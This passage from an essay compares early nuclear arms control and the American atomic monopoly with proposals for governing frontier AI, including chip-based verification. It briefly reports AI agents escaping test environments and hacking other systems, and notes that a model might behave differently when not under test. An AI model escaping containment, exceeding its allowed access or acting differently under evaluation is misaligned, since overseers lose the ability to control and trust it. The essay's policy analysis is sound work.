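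AI researchers also have skills that companies compete for. By July 1945 Oak Ridge and Hanford were making uranium-235 and plutonium without much help from Chicago, so all 70 signers could probably have resigned without delaying either bombing. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had not slowed the work either. An AI company has to keep training new models, so it would suffer if many of its best researchers left. But a researcher who moves to a rival helps the rival catch up, and the threat to leave may become weaker as AI does more of the work. Axios reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by June.

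Nobody who could order or stop the bombing signed the 1945 petition. "Pacing the Frontier" is more likely to have some effect because chief executives and chief scientists signed it, and Amodei could delay his own company's training. But it is poor evidence of what employees can achieve against their employers' wishes, because several employers already agreed with it. The February letter is a better test, since its signers wanted Google and OpenAI to refuse a powerful customer.

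### When experts had the most influence

Physicists had the most influence over the American bomb when only they could judge whether one was possible. The letter Einstein signed in 1939 got them a committee and a little money, and two years later the MAUD report helped persuade Roosevelt to fund a much larger effort. In 1943 and 1944 Oppenheimer and Parsons could still choose what kind of weapon it would be. By the summer of 1945 the government had the material, the design and the aircraft, and no longer needed the scientists' agreement.

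The scientists' request had also changed, so it is hard to say how much the timing mattered. From 1939 to 1941 they were offering officials a weapon, while in 1945 the dissenters wanted officials to hold one back. Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 for openness with the Soviet Union and failed, even though he was famous and made his case early. The voluntary review of fission papers in 1940 is a better precedent for restraint. It worked because physicists and journal editors controlled what they published and did not need a government's permission.

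AI employees have the most control over decisions their companies make before a model is finished, such as what to train it to do, which dangerous abilities to test for, and whether outsiders can examine it. Some of these decisions may look as technical as Oppenheimer's proposal to postpone the underwater bomb did in December 1943.

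## The attempt at international control, 1944–1946

Niels Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 was the first serious attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race. Two years later, the United States formally offered to hand its atomic plants to an international authority and, at the end of the process, to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union did not accept the offer, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

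People who want an international agreement on AI disagree about what to learn from this. Hatz describes a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the American design as a model for controlling new technologies. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, concludes that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Which of them is right depends on why the offer failed. A better proposal might work for AI if leaders missed a real chance in 1946, but if no proposal could have succeeded then, people designing one for AI should worry less about its details than about whether the main rivals want it.

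### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943. British officials in London told him how far the Allied project had got, and he concluded that a bomb might be only months away. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. He thought that hiding it from an ally until then would destroy the trust any postwar agreement needed.

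Bohr warned Roosevelt in a July 1944 memorandum that without an agreement on control, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He later quoted the memorandum in an open letter to the United Nations (Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the memorandum did not explain how control would work. In March 1945 Bohr added that every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, would have to be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would adjust the rules as the technology changed.

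Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944. Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would keep Churchill from understanding him. Churchill was busy with the coming invasion of Normandy, and he seems to have talked to his science adviser about other matters without letting Bohr finish. Roosevelt, whom Bohr met on 26 August, was much friendlier and promised to raise Bohr's ideas with Churchill.

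The two leaders met three weeks later at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Their memorandum begins by rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the project to seek an international agreement, and says that they might use the bomb on Japan. In Churchill's copy, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces (Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*), the third and last point calls for enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The State Department's published text omits this point. Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

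Churchill was suspicious partly because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had shown the letter to the British secret service and written his refusal with its help. He had also discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no clearance. *Bush's Memo of Conference*, written a few days after the Hyde Park meeting, records that Vannevar Bush and Churchill's own adviser both defended Bohr to Roosevelt.

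Taking Bohr's advice to tell Stalin about the project would have given away little, since Stalin's spies had already reported it, and Bohr hoped it would build confidence. The Soviet bomb effort was also still small in 1944, so Stalin had not yet committed a large part of the economy to it. These are the best reasons for thinking that Churchill and Roosevelt missed a chance. But Stalin had started his project in 1942 without any promise or threat from Washington, and Bohr was proposing only a conversation, without terms for Stalin to accept. Telling him might have improved the talks of 1946, but it is much less likely that it would have persuaded him to go without a bomb.

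### How control became American policy

After Hiroshima, many of the project's scientists campaigned publicly for international control. On 15 November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. They proposed a United Nations commission to deal with the problem.

That month Bush drew up a plan in stages. Countries would begin by sharing basic science, then admit UN inspectors and exchange more practical knowledge, and in the last stage the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, adopted a modified version. Byrnes had been hawkish about the bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe say he changed his mind when he found that having it did not help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. In Moscow in December, Stalin agreed to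 the commission, and the UN General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

The United States still needed a proposal to put to the new commission. Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, as the other members. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They spent seven weeks on the problem and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Their report, dated 16 March 1946, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

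In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the most popular proposal, a treaty banning atomic bombs with inspectors to enforce it, and unanimously rejected it. Fuel for power stations and material for bombs come from mostly the same mines, plants and reactors, so inspectors would have to judge what the owner of a lawful plant intended to do with its output. By one estimate, guarding a single gaseous diffusion plant would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of, and few good scientists would want a career in inspection. Countries would also suspect one another of cheating, which would give each of them a reason to cheat.

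The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over the dangerous work from individual countries. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. If a country opened its own uranium mine, the mine would be illegal whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light", and other governments would not have to wait for proof that anyone was making a bomb.

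This works only because every route to a bomb begins with uranium. Thorium can help, but only if one already has a good deal of uranium. The consultants wrote that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protecting against its misuse would be vastly more difficult.

Countries and companies could still do work that the consultants considered safe, under licence from the Authority. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have mixed with a material meant to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was. The consultants realised that a country could remove the added material with enough effort. They estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such power station would need two or three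 years to make a small number of bombs. They also expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move, so they wanted the Authority to do leading research of its own in order to recognise new dangers.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, so the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the major countries. If a government seized those on its own territory, its rivals could do the same. Countries could still have built bombs under the plan, but the major powers would have been roughly equally close to building one, and each would have had notice if another started.

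The Acheson–Lilienthal report put off dealing with the American bombs. The consultants wanted the Atomic Development Authority to begin with a worldwide survey of uranium and thorium, because the rest of the plan depended on it. The committee's covering letter, which Groves signed, stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the talks began, or even when the Authority opened. The United States would have to reveal some secrets early, and the committee thought these might cut up to a year from the five a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb. The consultants noted that if the system collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its plants.

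### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he kept the Authority and its monopoly but added two demands. Countries that broke the agreement should face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and the permanent members of the Security Council should lose their veto when the offence concerned atomic energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

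Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share all its know-how once the control system was operating effectively. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little at first and could abandon the process partway through without losing much. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory early on to the survey of raw materials. Baruch made this sequence prominent, but it was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which put raw materials first and left the date for ending bomb production to American policy.

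Another change gave private firms a larger role in mining and refining. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch wanted to protect business, to reduce the risk to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and to avoid looking like a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report.

On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a three-page draft treaty that put prohibition first (Gromyko 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*).

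| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them, with more mining left to private firms | Countries keep them |
| Checking | The Authority's own staff, plus licences and inspection for safe work | Much the same | A committee under the Security Council |
| Punishment | Left to other countries once they have a warning | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
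| American bombs | Given up at a later stage | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Each side's terms required the other to act first. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union reveal its uranium while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have had the United States destroy its bombs before anyone had shown that inspection of the Soviet Union could work.

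The two delegations also argued at length about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider probably worthless. If a major power had started making bombs, the only real penalty would have been a threat of war, which other countries could make without a vote. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto gave the Soviet Union a publicly defensible reason to refuse.

### The December 1946 vote

Gromyko told a committee of the commission in July that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had also thought inspection inadequate, but concluded that an international body should own the plants.

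The Soviet position softened in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* follows the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

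The commission had promised the Security Council a report by the end of the year. On the day of the vote, Poland tried to delay it, and Australia suggested that Poland and the Soviet Union might abstain and list the passages they disliked. The United States pressed for a decision after lunch, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations. Ten of the twelve members voted for the report, which contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote took place on 30 December, though some histories give the 31st. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a New York newspaper's account of it.

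The vote was ten to none, but the proposals still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them. Talks dragged on. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, and in October 1949, a month after Truman announced the Soviet test, a committee of the powers involved reported that they still disagreed fundamentally about sovereignty (ICAAD).

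### Why it failed

Stalin made the bomb his country's top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The cables show that he and Molotov took care over the Soviet position at the UN, but according to the Wilson Center's account, this does not show that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko was describing another man's intentions from memory, but his view fits what Stalin did.

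The American government had its own reasons for keeping the bomb. It was rapidly bringing its soldiers home from Europe while a large Soviet army remained there, and it relied on the bomb to offset that army, according to OSTI's *international control*. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration had given up any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. It kept making bombs during the talks, and in July it exploded two at Bikini Atoll.

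The Soviet Union would have given up more secrecy than the United States by accepting inspection. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants expected Americans to resent foreign inspectors as much as anyone, but a good deal about American industry was already public. The Soviet government kept even its mines secret. A survey would have shown American officials how much uranium the Soviet Union had, which their intelligence analysts got wrong a few months later.

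Relations with the Soviet Union were also getting worse for reasons that had little to do with atomic energy. In the weeks before the consultants finished their report, newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long and influential telegram about Soviet hostility.

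Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes might each have been enough. The historian Barton Bernstein had made a similar argument in a 1974 article, that neither country was prepared to take the risks the other required. Stalin's cables, as the Wilson Center describes them, fit this view, which weakens the popular claim that Baruch ruined a promising plan by adding punishment and attacking the veto. Without those additions, the Soviet Union would still have had to admit surveyors to its territory while the United States kept its bombs.

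The United States could conceivably have made a more generous offer by halting bomb production when the talks opened. That would have tested whether Stalin's refusal depended on what he expected of Truman. He would probably have continued his bomb project in secret, since no one could yet have checked. The case for a missed chance is therefore weaker for 1946 than for 1944, when the Soviet project was small and nobody had yet used a bomb.

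### The McMahon Act and the break with Britain

Meanwhile, Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy at home. Many project scientists opposed a bill of October 1945 because they thought it would leave the army too much power. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and Truman signed it into law on 1 August 1946, while the UN talks were under way. A commission of five civilians took over from the army at the start of 1947, with Lilienthal as its first chairman.

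Under the McMahon Act, the government owned all uranium-235 and plutonium in the country and the plants that made them. Congress thus put the dangerous activities in the United States under a single owner, as the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted to do worldwide.

The act also barred the government from sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Secrecy at home therefore depended on the UN negotiations, and it continued after they failed. Britain was the first country harmed, although Roosevelt had promised the British at Hyde Park "full collaboration" after the war for military and commercial purposes. Most members of Congress did not know about the promise. Even the officials in charge had lacked an authenticated text after Roosevelt died, and Stimson had to ask the British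 for a photograph of theirs (Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb, partly because of a U.S. law meant to limit the spread of atomic weapons. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, and close cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

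The world eventually settled for much less than either side had proposed in 1946. President Eisenhower suggested an international atomic agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The Soviet Union joined the negotiations partly for political influence and backed India and other developing countries when they objected to strict safeguards. The agency helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material from civilian use to weapons, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its enrichment plants.

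The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, extended these checks. The five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them, and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other signatories promised not to acquire any, and in return kept the right to civilian nuclear energy under IAEA inspection.

Today's system of inspecting national plants is one that the consultants of 1946 thought offered "no prospect of security". It somewhat resembles a Soviet proposal of June 1947 for regular inspection of plants that countries would continue to own. The consultants were right that inspectors would miss things. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. But their verdict was too harsh, because nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them. Inspection is not the only reason,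 since many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection.

Hatz reviews a 2025 study for RAND, an American research organisation, in which Boudreaux and colleagues compared the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's offer as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in holding back together.

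Their argument about mutual interest is persuasive, but their lesson about fairness needs a qualification. The nuclear treaty also locked in an advantage for five countries over everyone else, and most of the world signed it. Unlike the 1946 plan, it gave the Soviet Union a share of the advantage. An AI agreement that favoured both the United States and China might therefore be easier to reach than a fair one. Hatz reports the same worry about proposals for a "club" of advanced countries, which could divide the world in a way that critics of the nuclear treaty already object to.

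### What Zaidi and Dafoe learn from the Baruch Plan

Because there was only one attempt, Zaidi and Dafoe draw their lessons mainly from how people behaved during it rather than from its outcome. They find that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough. This is their best-supported lesson, since the American government did propose to internationalise its atomic industry.

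They also find that people supported international control for different reasons, and that the support of "realists", who think mainly about national power, may be crucial. Groves, who signed the covering letter, is a good example. He had wanted the bomb to keep the United States ahead, and the letter reassured readers like him that bomb production could continue. This made the plan easier for Washington to support but harder for Moscow to accept. An American AI proposal that wins over people who want to beat China could be harder for China to accept for the same reason.

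Their other lessons concern how governments work. Officials muddled through with poor information and short-term aims, and secrecy shaped the debate. Scientists had real power over the proposals, though opponents could dismiss them as politically naive. Cooperation was also risky, because a country that negotiates in good faith might lose ground to one that does not.

Besides AI's private ownership and commercial value, Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference from nuclear weapons, which stop adding much to a country's security once it has enough to survive an attack and retaliate. They see no comparable plateau for AI, and countries accept a limit on capability much more easily when exceeding it brings little advantage. Other conditions are more favourable to international control of AI, since today's great powers know far more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union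 did, and their economic systems are less opposed.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the Baruch Plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty. It cites the Soviet–American arms limits of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can still cooperate. Both sides could accept those limits partly because each kept its own weapons.

### What inspectors could count in AI

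Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, so governments could control training by tracking the chips. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory and check that they are where their owners say.

Several AI proposals build on this history. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries that joined would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might need something like the IAEA. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, which would provide the swift punishment Baruch wanted without a treaty.

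The hardest part of the 1946 design to copy for AI would be its red light, the rule that a nation's mere possession of a uranium mine would signal a violation. Uranium then had few ordinary uses, so banning national mines would have disrupted little other industry. AI companies use the same data centres to train new models and to serve millions of customers, and no government would make it illegal to own one. An inspector would therefore have to determine whether the owner of a lawful data centre was using it unlawfully, which is the kind of problem the consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid.

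A treaty could instead forbid training any model with more than a set amount of computation outside the agreed system. The European Union's AI Act already uses a similar threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risks, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking such limits by having chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips to see whether the saved copies matched the company's declared training.

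The threshold would have to change over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. A threshold that covers every dangerous model this year might miss some next year. The 1946 consultants foresaw this difficulty with reactors and explosives, and concluded that only an agency at the forefront of the field could revise the threshold. An AI inspectorate with that much knowledge would hold the most valuable secrets of every company it inspected. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's finding, from the history of cooperation on nuclear safety, that countries need a high degree of trust to share complex safety technology because sharing it risks exposing sensitive information.

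Some things that matter in AI cannot be counted. An accountant can weigh a stock of plutonium and notice that a kilogram is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. A new training method might exist only in a few researchers' heads. An inspector cannot judge from the size of a data centre whether a model can deceive its developers or help someone attack a power grid. That requires testing the model, which might behave differently when it is not under test.

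An AI agreement would also give less warning if it broke down. Baruch estimated that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might need twelve months to make a bomb, or perhaps much less if it had prepared secretly. A government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model almost at once. The consultants hoped that spreading plants among countries would discourage seizure. Spreading data centres might still do the same, but only if the models in each were about equally good. Chip inspection therefore suits an agreement not to train certain models better than one about who may use existing models.

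### How far governments had gone by late 2026

In January 1946 the UN created a commission to make specific proposals for controlling atomic energy and eliminating atomic weapons. No equivalent body exists for AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but the panel's job is to summarise evidence, not to recommend policy. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit how capable a system either country may build.

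The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, tightening the rules at some times and loosening them at others. These controls resemble Groves's purchases of uranium more than an agreement, because China has no say in the rules and gets nothing for accepting them. Within the United States, the commitments that six companies made to the White House in autumn 2026 are voluntary. "Pacing the Frontier" assumed that the tools for slowing AI research still had to be developed.

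The European Union has gone furthest in giving an international body powers over AI companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). These powers cover American companies that want European customers, but the Commission cannot stop them from training models in the United States.

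It may not be able to inspect their testing either. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests (The Next Web, "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports", October 2026). If they are right, European inspectors can examine a model a company sells but not one it is still testing.

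## What the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 brought

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs while the talks on international control failed, and it remained so until August 1949. People who want to win a race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner could dictate terms to everyone else. The American monopoly is the closest historical test of that assumption.

During those four years the Soviet Union installed communist governments in most of Eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin. It did not attack Western Europe, though American planners thought it could overrun the region within months. Historians can therefore argue either that the monopoly achieved little or that its main achievement was preventing a war.

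### The stockpile

Few people in the American government knew how many bombs it had. The table comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), which first made the total for 1949 public.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
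| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 35.25 |

American factories added only four bombs to the nuclear arsenal in 1947, the year Truman promised Greece and Turkey help against communism. Someone present when Truman learned how small the arsenal was recalled that he "looked grim and gray" (American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers*, 2002). The arsenal peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967, according to the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

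American military planners estimated that they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The stockpile did not pass that number until 1951, two years after the first Soviet nuclear test ended the monopoly.

### Aircraft, crews and custody

Even the bombs that existed were hard to use, as Avey (2019) describes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Until 1948 only the B-29 bomber could carry an atomic bomb, and only 30 to 35 B-29s had the necessary modifications. They all belonged to one group in New Mexico and would have had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Together the crews could prepare two a day, so preparing the whole stockpile would have taken more than three weeks.

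The bombers would probably also have missed their targets. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, which flew the atomic bombers, and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target. About half of the simulated bombs fell more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) away, too far for a bomb like the one used on Hiroshima to destroy the target.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, not the armed forces, held the bombs, and in July 1948 Truman refused the defence secretary's request to transfer them to the military. That September he approved a policy that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons in a war. He told the defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that he would if necessary.

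War plans reflected these limits. American and British troops would leave the European mainland and hold Britain and the area around Suez while bombers slowly attacked Soviet industry. The planners did not expect bombing alone to defeat the Soviet Union, so they also expected to raise a large army and perhaps retake Europe, much as the Allies had just done.

### Japan's surrender

Japan's government is the only one to have surrendered after an atomic attack, and people disputed the reason from the start. Churchill said the bomb had brought peace, while the Soviet newspaper Izvestia angrily denied it and credited the Soviet declaration of war (Time's *First Atomic Returns*).

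Evidence supports both views. On 8 August 1945, after Hiroshima but before the Soviet attack, Emperor Hirohito told his foreign minister that the war had to end, citing the new weapon. Japan's war council, however, met to discuss surrender only on the morning of 9 August, hours after Soviet troops had invaded Manchuria. Until then its members had hoped Moscow would help negotiate better terms. Hirohito's broadcast announcing the surrender mentioned a new and cruel bomb, but his message to the armed forces two days later cited the Soviet attack and did not mention the bomb.

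Neither answer would tell us much about what a monopoly can achieve in peacetime. Japan had already lost its navy and much of its industry when the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. Even then, Japan's first offer of surrender required that the emperor keep his powers. After the war, American leaders had to get results from the bomb without dropping it.

### The London conference and Eastern Europe

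Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union more agreeable, an approach historians call atomic diplomacy. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes wanted to negotiate with the bomb in his pocket. Before the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, Byrnes begged Stimson not to advise Truman to propose international talks about atomic energy. He still opposed such talks in October, saying that the government should first see whether it could "work out a decent peace" (State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy*).

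The London meeting was the first test of this approach, and it failed. The United States and Britain refused to discuss peace treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had more democratic governments. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* (Pechatnov, 1999) follows the conference through Stalin's cables to his foreign minister, Molotov. Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania and to show "absolute adamancy" even if the Americans offered some. He did not mind if the conference failed, because he thought the failure would be Byrnes's. Molotov was willing to make a deal if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, where Stalin wanted a share in running the occupation. They gave way on neither, and the conference ended without a joint statement.

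Pechatnov argues that Stalin was especially tough because he thought toughness was the best way to devalue America's "atomic ace". If so, the bomb made Stalin harder to bargain with. But in the cables that Pechatnov quotes from the conference, Stalin wrote about Romania, Japan and procedure and did not mention the bomb, so the link between the bomb and his toughness is Pechatnov's inference. Stalin would probably have held on to Romania in any case. In December Byrnes accepted token changes in the Romanian and Bulgarian governments, and Stalin accepted a token role in Japan.

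The monopoly did not loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Communists consolidated their power in Poland and Hungary and seized it in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Red Army had occupied most of the region since the war, and Soviet leaders had no reason to think that Truman would start an atomic war over who governed a country like Romania.

Stalin did give way elsewhere. In August 1945 he asked Truman for an occupation zone in northern Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido. In 1946 Stalin withdrew his troops from Iran, two months late, and dropped a demand for shared control of the Turkish Straits. Truman suggested in his memoirs that he had got the Soviet Union out of Iran by threatening to use the bomb, but according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich 2017), he never made such a threat.

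### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and waterways between western Germany and the American, British and French sectors of Berlin. The three Western powers were introducing a new currency and preparing to set up a West German state, which Stalin saw as a grave threat. He acted without waiting for his own atomic bomb, although the United States had about fifty.

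During the Berlin blockade, Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Western powers broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. On one day in April 1949 they delivered almost 13,000 tons, and Stalin ended the blockade on 12 May (University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*). The Western powers stayed in Berlin and went ahead with the West German state.

Avey thinks the bomb explains why Stalin was careful. Soviet forces hardly interfered with the airlift, although jamming Western radar would have badly disrupted it. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed flights into the city. Western Berliners could still buy goods from the Soviet zone, and in October 1948 American intelligence reported that this trade met most of their needs. Stalin did not prepare his army for a wider war, and he accepted defeat when he could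 have escalated.

Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an American atomic attack when making decisions about Berlin. There is better evidence that they feared such an attack in general. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that "the balance has been broken" and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. After the Soviet test in 1949, he said that if it had come a year or so later, the Americans might have tried out their bomb on the Soviet Union.

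These fears support the argument that the monopoly protected Western Europe. In 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions there, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe outside its own borders and some 135 more at home. But the Soviet Union also had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States, having just lost more than twenty million people, and few senior American officials thought Stalin planned to start one. The bomb probably made him more cautious, but nobody can show that he would have invaded without it.

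### Research on nuclear threats

Political scientists distinguish between deterrence, which means threatening an opponent to stop it from doing something, and compellence, which means threatening it to make it change course or give something up. Stalin's caution over Berlin could count as a success for deterrence, but getting him out of Romania would have taken compellence.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examines more than 200 compellent military threats made between 1918 and 2001 and finds that threats from states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to work than threats from other states. In the 2017 book that followed, threats from nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and threats from states without nuclear weapons 32 per cent. Threats from nuclear states against targets without nuclear weapons had the lowest success rate, 16 per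 cent. Perkovich, who reviewed the book favourably, notes that nuclear states succeeded only ten times, and that three of those successes came from one event, in which the United States, France and Britain all threatened Serbia over its artillery around Sarajevo.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by saying that a compellent threat tends to work if the state making it could seize what it wants or carry out the threat without much harm to its own interests. An atomic bomb can destroy a city but is a poor way to capture one, and dropping one would seriously harm the interests of the state that used it, both abroad and at home.

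Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020) discuss weaknesses in these numbers in *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book. Ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and they may also choose harder disputes. A state that gets stronger may ask for more, so it can fail as often as before while gaining more each time it succeeds. Only 19 of the cases involved an open nuclear threat. Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers, compares the other cases to a traffic officer whose holstered gun probably makes no difference when she directs cars.

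CNAS (2014), an American think tank, compares Sechser and Fuhrmann's paper with a rival study by Matthew Kroenig, which found that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. But Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so his result does not bear directly on a monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation fits 1945 to 1949 better than their percentages, which pool very different countries and decades. Byrnes could not use the bomb to take Romania, and Stalin knew how much Truman stood to lose by using it.

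### Why the United States did not attack first

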